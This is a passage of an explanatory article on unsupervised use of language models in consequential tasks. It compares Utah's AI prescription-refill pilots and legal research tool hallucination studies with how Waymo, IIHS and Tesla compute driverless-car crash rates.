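# Leaving language models unsupervised in consequential work, and the comparison with self-driving car error rates

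## Language models acting alone, driverless cars, and why the two are compared

Language models are AI systems that learn to produce text by training on large collections of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. For most of their short history, a person read what they wrote before it had any effect. That is changing, and when people argue over whether it should, they often compare language models with driverless cars, which already do dangerous work in public with nobody at the controls.

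In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a driverless taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The taxi belonged to Waymo, a company backed by Google's parent Alphabet. The officers wrote no ticket because, as Newsday (2025) reported, their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". Prescription refills in Utah may soon also go ahead without a person overseeing each one. Doctronic, a company, runs a chatbot there that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Its agreement with the state provides for a second phase, subject to further approval, in which the chatbot may send a refill straight to the pharmacist without a doctor reading it first. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each refill would still carry a licensed physician's name, under a protocol that physicians set in advance. Unlike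 the taxi, which had no driver to fine, the refill would have a responsible doctor, though one who had never seen it. In October 2026 the second phase had not begun, and a physician still had to approve every proposal, as Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported.

### From text to action

A language model builds its output by repeatedly guessing what should come next. On its own it can only produce words. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, so that some of those words run code, send messages or change records. Doctronic's system, which Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes as based on a large language model, is an agent in this sense. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that, to handle a refill, the chatbot confirms who the patient is, asks about medicines and medical history, and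 checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy, the only step that changes anything outside the conversation.

A task is consequential when an error in it can seriously harm someone's health, finances, liberty, legal position or safety. Refilling a blood-pressure drug is a mild example. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considers how severe the harm from a wrong answer would be and how hard it would be to undo, and asks for more evidence as the risk rises. Its prescribing pilots have therefore excluded controlled substances and emergency care. The office has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

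Whether an error can be undone matters more to the comparison than it may seem. Unlike a driving error halfway through a turn, a wrong prescription refill leaves time for correction. It passes through a pharmacist, who can send it back to a physician, and the patient may not take the first pill until the next morning.

### Who checks, and when

Nolla Health, a New York company whose app prescribes acne creams in Utah, will reduce physician oversight in stages during its pilot. The app uses a face scan and a medical history rather than conversation alone, but the same schedule would suit a chatbot equally well. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the software sends prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews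 them afterwards, once a week. From then on, a physician spot-checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month, so up to 90% need no physician review.

Three degrees of supervision appear there: a person approves each output, a person audits the outputs afterwards, or nobody checks. In the fourth, which falls between approval and audit, a person watches the machine work and can step in, as a programmer does when following an agent's edits on the screen.

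A system is unsupervised when no person checks its output or action before it takes effect. By that test, Nolla's software is unsupervised even though a doctor reads every prescription in a weekly review, because the patient may have been using the cream for days by then. Such a review protects later patients if someone acts on its findings. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes a plan for refills at August AI, another company with a Utah pilot. Licensed prescribers will review refills before they reach the patient, and will move to reviewing them afterward only in later phases.

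Most people know the arrangement of watching and stepping in from cars. SAE International, an engineering body, numbers the levels of driving automation. Driver assistance is Level 2, where the system steers and brakes but a human driver must watch the road and take over when needed. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. A driverless car, at Level 4, drives itself within set areas and conditions, with no human driver responsible. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* places Waymo's taxi service at that level. People still monitor such fleets remotely and go out to rescue stuck cars, but nobody in the car is there to take over the driving.

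A physician can sign each refill a language model proposes, but no one could approve a car's every steering movement in time. This is an advantage for language models, because a company can hold their work for approval and record where reviewers agree or disagree with it before any of it reaches a patient, whereas a car on a public road has to be driving to show what it can do.

### How cars became the yardstick

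The comparison began mostly as a warning. In 2022, Alyssa Vance estimated how rarely human drivers fail, to show how far AI still had to go. Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, has since called the progress from 90% to 99% to 99.9% reliability a "march of nines". Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, set out the warning as five lessons in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in IEEE Spectrum in July 2023. She began from the premise that the AI in vehicles works on the same principles as ChatGPT. Both use statistics to guess what comes next, a word in one case and a steering input in the other, and neither understands the situation it is in.

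Cummings's first lesson is that automation moves human error from the driver, at the end of a chain of events, to the programmer, at the beginning, where it can stay hidden in the code. The industry often says that drivers cause 94% of crashes, but she notes that NHTSA, in its own report, described the driver's error only as the last event in the chain and warned against reading it as the cause. Her second lesson is that nobody can list all the failures in advance. Cars from several makers brake hard for no obvious reason, a fault known as phantom braking, and a language model's reply can change when a user reorders the words of a request.

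The third lesson, that a probability estimate is no substitute for judgement when information is limited, rests largely on one crash. In June 2022 a driverless taxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, began a left turn along a path that was clear enough. Halfway through, its software predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The taxi braked and stopped in the middle of the intersection, and the Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars. Cummings calls this the worst decision available. *Deploying AI*, a set of slides by Cummings on the same five lessons, also quotes a more favourable account, in which the car faced two risky scenarios and took the one with the least potential for a serious collision. A single crash cannot settle which account is right, because a reasonable decision can still end in a collision.

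The fourth lesson is that models need maintenance. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its model placed the rear of the bus where an ordinary bus would end and rejected the correct laser readings. A model becomes outdated as streets change, and Cummings expects the same of language models, which cannot learn something new until it appears often enough in their training data. An agent can partly avoid this problem by looking up current information, as Doctronic's chatbot does when it reads a patient's prescriptions from a database, but a lookup does not change how the model reasons about what it finds. The last lesson concerns the system around the machine. Stopping when in doubt is a sound rule for one car, but when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and stopped at the same time, they trapped another driver in a traffic jam.

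The slides present all five as lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker", but nearly all the evidence for them comes from cars.

Some of that evidence is also out of date. Cummings wrote in 2023 that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice the rate of rear-end collisions of human-driven cars. By June 2026, Waymo had counted 88 rear-end crashes with a reported injury, compared with an estimated 169 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It counted 15 injury crashes at intersections, where the Cruise crash happened, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers. These are Waymo's figures about itself, and they cover only crashes with injuries. Cummings's claim also included minor bumps, which driverless operators must report and human drivers often don't. Her claim therefore no longer holds for Waymo's injury crashes, though it may still hold for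 minor collisions. An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo had fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, except in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

She also linked at least 25 deaths to automotive AI, but that count includes driver assistance as well as driverless cars, so Waymo's record has no bearing on it. Her article opens with a death that involved Autopilot. The 758 complaints of phantom braking that NHTSA cited in a May 2022 letter also concerned Teslas with a driver at the wheel. Using such numbers against driverless taxis, or Waymo's numbers to defend Autopilot, confuses different levels of automation.

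Her complaint that regulation of AI in vehicles "isn't happening yet" was partly out of date within months. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer with more than 50 years in the field, describes the changes in *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, a 2024 opinion piece in Scientific American. California withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless taxis after the company failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a trapped victim. NHTSA agreed a recall with Tesla because Autopilot lacked adequate safeguards against misuse by drivers. Shladover still thought the rules far too weak, for a reason directly relevant to language models.

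He argues that driving software must be much more accurate and dependable than the language models behind desktop and phone apps, because its errors can kill passengers and other people on the road. Human drivers are hard to match. In the United States, a fatal crash happens about once in 3.6 million hours of driving, or 411 years of continuous driving, and a crash with injuries about once in 61,000 hours, or seven years. Complex software rarely runs that long without failing. He therefore wants developers to operate their systems only where they have shown them to be safe, to report near misses as well as crashes, and to submit a safety case, a documented argument backed by test data, before they put a car on the road.

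Cummings had made the same contrast more bluntly in IEEE Spectrum, writing that a language model may give you nonsense but a car can kill you. Both were describing a chatbot whose reader could simply ignore a bad answer. The contrast weakens when the same model is connected to a pharmacy, because the pharmacy may then dispense medicine on the basis of that answer. Shladover's argument still holds, but it no longer excuses language models. If the standard depends on the harm an error can do, a chatbot that renews prescriptions for diabetes and depression should meet a higher standard than one that drafts emails. Doctronic's pilot, which renews such prescriptions, covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

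### Three claims inside one comparison

People who compare language models with driverless cars may mean that the models make errors more often, that they make errors in the same way, or that they will come to work unsupervised by the same process. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false. Cummings's article moves from shared principles to rules for AI in general without giving an error rate for any language model.

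Comparing how often language models and driverless cars err requires deciding what counts as an error and what to divide the count by. For cars, a crash is a fairly clear event and miles are a natural denominator. In Utah, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's system proposed, according to Origo, but the other 9% were not necessarily errors that would have hurt someone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported, in an update about three months into the pilot, that the disagreements so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", with no serious safety incident. The standards of comparison also differ. Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with the rate at which people crash under similar conditions. The Utah figure treats the doctor's judgment as correct, so it doesn't account for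 doctors' mistakes.

Cummings argues at length that language models and driverless cars make the same kind of error. A car that behaves differently when the sun moves does look much like a chatbot that answers differently when the words of a question are reordered. But a car repeats a small set of actions on roads its makers have chosen, while people can type anything into a chatbot. A bad turn is also evident within seconds, whereas a bad prescription refill may take weeks to do harm and may never be traced to its source. It is unclear whether the errors share enough of a cause for a remedy that worked on cars to work on text, or are alike only on the surface.

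The record of driverless cars can support either side of the argument over letting language models work alone. A sceptic can point to the years of supervised testing and to Cruise's lost permit. Someone who wants to remove the supervisor can answer that Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for the human benchmark. Utah's procedure for prescription refills broadly resembles the one used for the cars. A list of permitted drugs limits what the AI may handle, as a service map limits where a car may drive, and a company must reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before their review is relaxed. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told reporters that AI practising medicine on its own should meet the standards set for humans, and doubted that it could, according to HealthDay. It is unclear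 how many refills it would take to show that he is wrong, or whether success with refills would be evidence that AI could handle the next task.

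## How often driverless cars crash, and how the figure is made

Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is a count of crashes divided by a count of miles. It means little without the same rate for human drivers, so the comparison depends on four counts. Each count involves decisions about what to include, and some of those decisions can determine whether the cars look safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

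### What counts as a crash

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. For the first four years, driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed the speed of each vehicle involved by less than 1 mph.

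Human drivers report much less. California and Texas generally expect drivers to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or does more than $1,000 of damage, and Arizona's threshold was $300. Many drivers don't report even those crashes, partly to avoid higher insurance premiums. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

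In June 2025 NHTSA narrowed its reporting rule. A crash without injuries now generally must be reported only if it does more than $1,000 of damage, if the driverless car struck something, or if no other vehicle was involved. This brought the rule closer to what human drivers must report, but it also treats a car that hits another differently from a car that gets hit, a distinction no human crash data make. Waymo (2025) therefore stopped comparing its cars with human drivers on minor-damage crashes. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and Waymo now bases its comparison on those crashes.

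Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved, inside or outside its car, reports being hurt. In one case, a rider fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into the path of a Waymo car. The collision with the car hurt nobody, but Waymo counted it because the same crash with a human driver would be recorded as an injury crash in police data. To stay consistent with that data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or made no contact with anything.

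Waymo writes these reports itself, although NHTSA can investigate if it suspects gaps. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if the police report has not arrived by publication, so its count of the worst crashes could be slightly low.

### Miles, and the human drivers on the other side

Waymo counts only the miles its cars drive with nobody in the driver's seat, including miles with no passengers. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 92.1 million such miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. For human drivers, it uses state crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways.

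A driverless fleet's crash rate is comparable to the national rate of crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile, because the company counts every crash one of its cars has but only its own cars' miles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Comparing a fleet's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

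Waymo then makes two adjustments that raise the human rate. It multiplies the recorded number of injury crashes by about 1.47, because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police. It also weights the human rate towards the districts where its taxis drive most, which are mainly dense areas where people crash more. In data to July 2024, that weighting raised the human injury rate from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles.

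Without the correction for unreported crashes, today's benchmark of 3.77 would fall to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. Removing the weighting for place as well, using the 2024 ratio, would reduce the gap to roughly two-thirds. But removing that weighting is unfair to Waymo, because its cars do drive in the crash-prone districts. The correction for unreported crashes is harder to judge, because it comes from a national estimate and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ from city to city.

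Comparing only crashes in which an airbag went off avoids this problem, because Waymo does not correct those figures for unreported crashes. Per million miles, its cars had 0.29 crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, compared with 1.61 for human drivers, which is also 82% fewer.

The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, which probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison. It cannot adjust because the official mileage data are annual averages. People crash more at night, and Waymo says the share of its miles driven overnight is about four times the average driver's, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

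### From the rates to 841 crashes

Over 271.3 million miles, a human rate of 3.77 would produce about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo's rate of 0.67 comes to about 182. The difference is the 841 that the company advertises:

(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 = 841

These are crashes an average driver would have been expected to have, so nobody can identify any particular one. In a September 2026 post, Waymo assumed that each crash would have injured at least one person, and so turned the number into "at least 841 people" who avoided injury.

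The total also depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for about 59% of the 841. The city's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times Phoenix's 1.95. Without San Francisco, Waymo's rate is still about 73% below the human one. A mistake in the San Francisco benchmark could therefore change the size of the headline number, but Waymo's rate would still be lower than the human one.

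Waymo's cars have 0.01 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo puts the difference at 55 crashes, or 95%, which implies that its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, one or two more would change Waymo's rate noticeably, but it would still be far below the human rate.

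The June figures were still the latest in late November 2026. The previous set, in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), covered about 220 million miles through March and showed the same 82% reduction in injury crashes. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transport institute, said there that the consistency across cities strengthened the conclusion, and that Waymo had given significant attention to making the comparison fair.

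### The IIHS study

The outside check came in July 2026 from Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, a research body that car insurers fund. They counted only the driverless crashes that a person would have reported, instead of scaling up the human crashes to include unreported ones.

The three researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, those with a person driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. That left 736, from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others. They read each company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and did not belong to a well-known company. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted both to be cautious.

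Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. These cars drove about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The crash rate depends heavily on which incidents the researchers count. The 736 incidents included 372 from driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 would have given a rate of about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human figure, while counting only the 25 the researchers felt sure about would have given 0.5.

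They acknowledge that their judgement is therefore the weak point. As a check, they looked at whether each report mentioned police involvement. It did for 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. They concluded that, if anything, they had counted too many crashes. But the noes were by far the largest group, so reports mentioned police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 counted. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion would still leave it more than 60% below the human rate.

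The study is also less independent than it may look. The crash reports and the mileage both came from Waymo, and two of the three researchers had previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. IIHS had submitted the paper to a journal, but it had not yet passed peer review. Still, the study used a separate method with different assumptions and reached a similar answer. It found an 81% reduction in injury crashes.

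The researchers also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, though that estimate is based on 13 crashes and its confidence interval just includes no difference. The three crashes involving cyclists were too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

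Austin was the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 3.48 for human drivers. The preprint gives the difference as 3% and the IIHS news release as 4%. Neither figure means much, because Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 driverless miles there. One fewer crash would have halved the rate, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports, from its own data, 0.52 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.25.

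### Why San Francisco gives two answers

IIHS reported 35% fewer crashes for Waymo in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both can be right.

| Crashes per million miles, Waymo v. people | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: injury crashes, 2021–2024 | IIHS: all police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 v. 1.95 | 0.25 v. 1.33 | 1.10 v. 4.63 |
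| San Francisco | 0.67 v. 6.71 | 0.31 v. 1.27 | 1.56 v. 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 v. 2.49 | 0.39 v. 1.73 | 1.16 v. 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.52 v. 3.25 | 0 v. 1.42 | 3.60 v. 3.48 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 v. 6.44 | not studied | not studied |
| All areas | 0.67 v. 3.77 | 0.28 v. 1.49 | 1.28 v. 4.06 |

Most of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of crash. The 35% figure covers every crash serious enough to report, including those that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found that Waymo's San Francisco rate was 76% lower than the human rate, which is much closer to 90%.

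Police records probably also make the 35% too low. Waymo's release notes describe systematic under-reporting of damage-only crashes in California, and the IIHS figures are consistent with this. Injury crashes make up more than half of the recorded crashes by human drivers in San Francisco, but only 29% in Phoenix. This could mean that minor crashes are rare in San Francisco or that the police there rarely record them. Arizona's lower damage threshold for recording a crash may also explain some of the difference.

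The remaining gap, from 76% to 90%, comes mostly from the human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high as IIHS's. Waymo added unreported injuries and weighted the rate towards the busy districts its cars serve, while IIHS did neither and averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland. The injury crash rate for Waymo's cars is also higher in Waymo's data, because Waymo counts any alleged injury, including some that IIHS judged nobody would have reported. The two datasets also cover different periods. IIHS counted five injury crashes in 16 million driverless miles in San Francisco, whereas Waymo's data now cover 82 million miles.

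It seems that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than San Francisco's drivers do, and that the size of the difference depends on a benchmark nobody can measure directly.

### What the rates leave out

Waymo chooses where its cars drive. None of the five cities in its comparison gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where the company still has few miles, and newer services such as those in Houston, Dallas and Nashville. Early in 2026 David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver, as Fortune (2026) reported. IIHS has since partly answered this, but it compared Waymo with all driving in the area, not with equivalent trips. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, against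 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower roads.

Fatal crashes are too rare to compare reliably. In the IIHS data, human drivers had about 0.02 fatal crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have had about one in the 50 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had none, which could be luck alone. The company still says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately, and it includes them in its figure for serious injuries.

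The injury rate also looks better than the driving alone would make it, because some of the cars that crash have nobody inside to hurt. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, the car had no occupants, and those crashes were less likely to injure anyone. Empty cars cannot explain all of Waymo's results, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

Neither Waymo nor IIHS removed crashes that were someone else's fault. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main cause in 10 of the 64 crashes. Insurance claims come closer to measuring blame. Waymo cites a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles. It found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. The second comparison partly addresses the common objection that the cars look safe only because they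 are newer than most.

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. As Teoh and colleagues point out, a car can beat it without being safe. A stricter test would use sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo pools results from every version of its software, so a fault serious enough to need a recall might barely affect the average.

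### Tesla and the missing miles

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS found 41 police-reportable crashes by Cruise cars with no driver aboard, but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not released the necessary mileage data. IIHS wants NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles reported separately. Waymo supports fuller reporting, but legislation has stalled in Congress, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*.

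The crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis depends on an outside estimate of their mileage. Tesla launched the service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The news site Electrek estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) compared this rate with two figures for human drivers. The robotaxis crashed about four times as often as people based on Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and eight times as often based on a figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, attributed to NHTSA.

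Neither multiple is reliable. The 500,000 figure is close to the national rate of crashes, not of crashed vehicles, so it probably contains the error described earlier. Both comparisons also compare every contact that Tesla had to report with the more serious crashes that people report. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* (2026) gives Waymo one crash every 98,000 miles on a similar raw count. That would make Waymo more than twice as bad as people, although IIHS found it far better.

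Comparing Tesla with Waymo on raw counts is somewhat fairer, and Tesla did worse on that comparison, even with monitors on board. The narrower federal rule probably also favored Tesla, because it took effect just before Tesla's service began, while many of Waymo's miles came under the old rule. But an outsider had estimated Tesla's mileage, and Tesla had redacted its crash descriptions, so nobody could sort the crashes as IIHS had sorted Waymo's. Five months after one crash, Tesla also changed its report from property damage only to an injury with hospital treatment.

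*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's claim in July 2026, when Tesla had not defined "notable". In October Tesla began publishing a safety report with mileage for each city. By 18 October its cars had driven 3.1 million miles with no safety monitor on board, two-thirds of them in Austin. Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, and estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance.

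Tesla's count of zero injuries depends on a narrow definition. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains that Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. In Tesla's example, another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Tesla left the crash out of its count, but Waymo would have included it.

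So Tesla's rate on Waymo's definition is at least one injury crash in 3.1 million miles, or 0.3 per million, and finding the actual rate would require going through the federal reports. If Tesla's estimate for human drivers also covers only first-contact crashes, then having none when human drivers would have had nine is good evidence that the cars seldom cause injuries by hitting things. The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is much weaker evidence, because Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had about half a collision over that distance, so an average driver would probably have had none either.

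Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Only four happened during driverless taxi work, all at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver. Tesla's city totals combine Cybercabs with its other cars, so they can't be used to calculate a separate rate for the Cybercab. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, Motorhead (2026) argues from the latest federal reports that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles. If so, Tesla's current crash rate may be worse than its average so far.

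NHTSA is also looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). None of those cars hit anyone, so the trips add to Tesla's mileage without adding to its crash count.

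## How often language models give wrong answers in law, medicine and news

Language models have no error record comparable to the one Waymo keeps of its cars' miles and crashes. Their errors are hard to notice because a wrong answer looks much like a right one, and the person reading it often asked because they didn't know the answer.

Researchers mostly measure error rates by writing questions, putting them to a product and marking the answers. The resulting rate applies to those questions, but not necessarily to the ones people really ask. Others count the errors that come to light in ordinary use, such as the invented cases that judges find in court filings. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many answers the products gave in total.

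A model's high score on a science exam is also weak evidence of how well it will do legal research or give medical advice. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged". Systems that answer expert-level questions in science and mathematics still struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work.

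### Legal research tools

Some of the best measurements of language model error rates come from law, partly because anyone with a good legal database can check whether a case exists. A language model answering from memory can convincingly cite a case that no court ever decided. Researchers call this kind of false output a hallucination.

Companies that sell legal research tried to prevent wrong answers by adding a search step, known as retrieval-augmented generation. The system first searches a database for relevant cases and statutes, then passes them to the language model with the question so that the model can work from their text. LexisNexis, one of the leading companies, advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free".

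Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such promises by putting more than 200 preregistered legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products, and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4. They reviewed the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point. The three legal products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4 did worse, so the legal products' search step seems to have helped, but it did not eliminate hallucinations.

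Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal products. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, refused to answer or gave no proper support for its answer on more than 60% of the questions. A tool can keep its hallucination rate low by seldom giving a full answer, so the rate means little without the share of questions answered.

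Confirming that a case exists would not expose some of the mistakes. In a trial question before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard that came from a real case but that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

Those products are now more than two years old. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools that the same two companies market for comparing the laws of all 50 US states. The test had 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state may take a food-stamp debt out of someone's unemployment benefit. The researchers took the correct answers from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile each year, which takes a team more than six months.

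Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering yes to everything would have scored about 50%.

Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often. It found 91% of the provisions in the government tables, but half of its yes answers were wrong, so a lawyer who trusted it would often cite powers that a state doesn't have. On the food-stamp question, it named 21 states that were not in the tables. Twenty of those were mistakes, some based on laws about child support. Lexis+ AI had the opposite problem and found only 29% of the provisions, so a lawyer who trusted it would miss most of the powers a state does have.

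How the researchers used each product also affected its score. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so they had to cut most of the background to each question. They asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions about all 50 states at once, then repeated them for three states at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

### What lawyers score on the same work

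The government tables also contained errors. Afane and colleagues had tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and it scored 83%. They then checked the 181 cases in which STARA's answer was yes and the tables' answer was no, and found that STARA was right in 135. The lawyers had missed those provisions. Correcting the answers raised STARA's score to 92%.

It also gives a human benchmark. The lawyers were wrong on at least 135 of 1,647 questions, or about 8%, the same as STARA's corrected error rate. Their true rate could be higher, because the researchers searched for omissions only where STARA disagreed with the tables. But reading 50 legal codes for scattered provisions is tedious work that suits software, so STARA may not match lawyers on tasks that need more judgement.

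Afane and colleagues did not fully recheck the two commercial products. On three types of question, they found that only 5 of the 47 extra provisions Westlaw's tool had reported were real. Even if all 135 corrections had favoured Westlaw's tool, its score would have risen only to about 66%. Lexis+ AI's score could have fallen, because it had probably missed many of the provisions that the lawyers missed.

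Software did better than lawyers in a direct comparison. *VLAIR*, a study by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, used 200 legal research questions typical of private practice. Several large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. In July 2025, Vals put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions over two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then scored each answer without knowing where it came from.

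The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy made up half of the score, and the quality of the sources and the presentation made up the rest. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81% and the lawyers scored 71%. The lawyers' accuracy score comes from a press release by Alexi about its own result.

These are average marks, with partial credit, so a score of 80% does not mean one answer in five was wrong. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and lost marks for leaving things out, but they had fewer scores of zero. The zeros matter more than the average for anyone deciding whether to let a product work unsupervised. Vals also left unanswered questions out of the products' accuracy scores.

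There are other reasons for caution. Vals let companies withdraw their products before publication, and neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis took part. Vals also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested. Its results for individual questions don't match its totals. It reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of nine points on the questions where they did better. That would put the AI products about 20 points ahead overall, but Vals reports a lead of five to nine, so it must have calculated some of these figures on a different basis.

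The poor results from Afane and colleagues are compatible with the good ones from Vals AI, because Afane and colleagues tested only the kind of work that Vals had found hardest. Vals included one question that covered all 50 states, and every participant struggled with it. Scores on its 14 questions about more than one jurisdiction were also 14 points lower on average than scores on the rest.

### Invented cases

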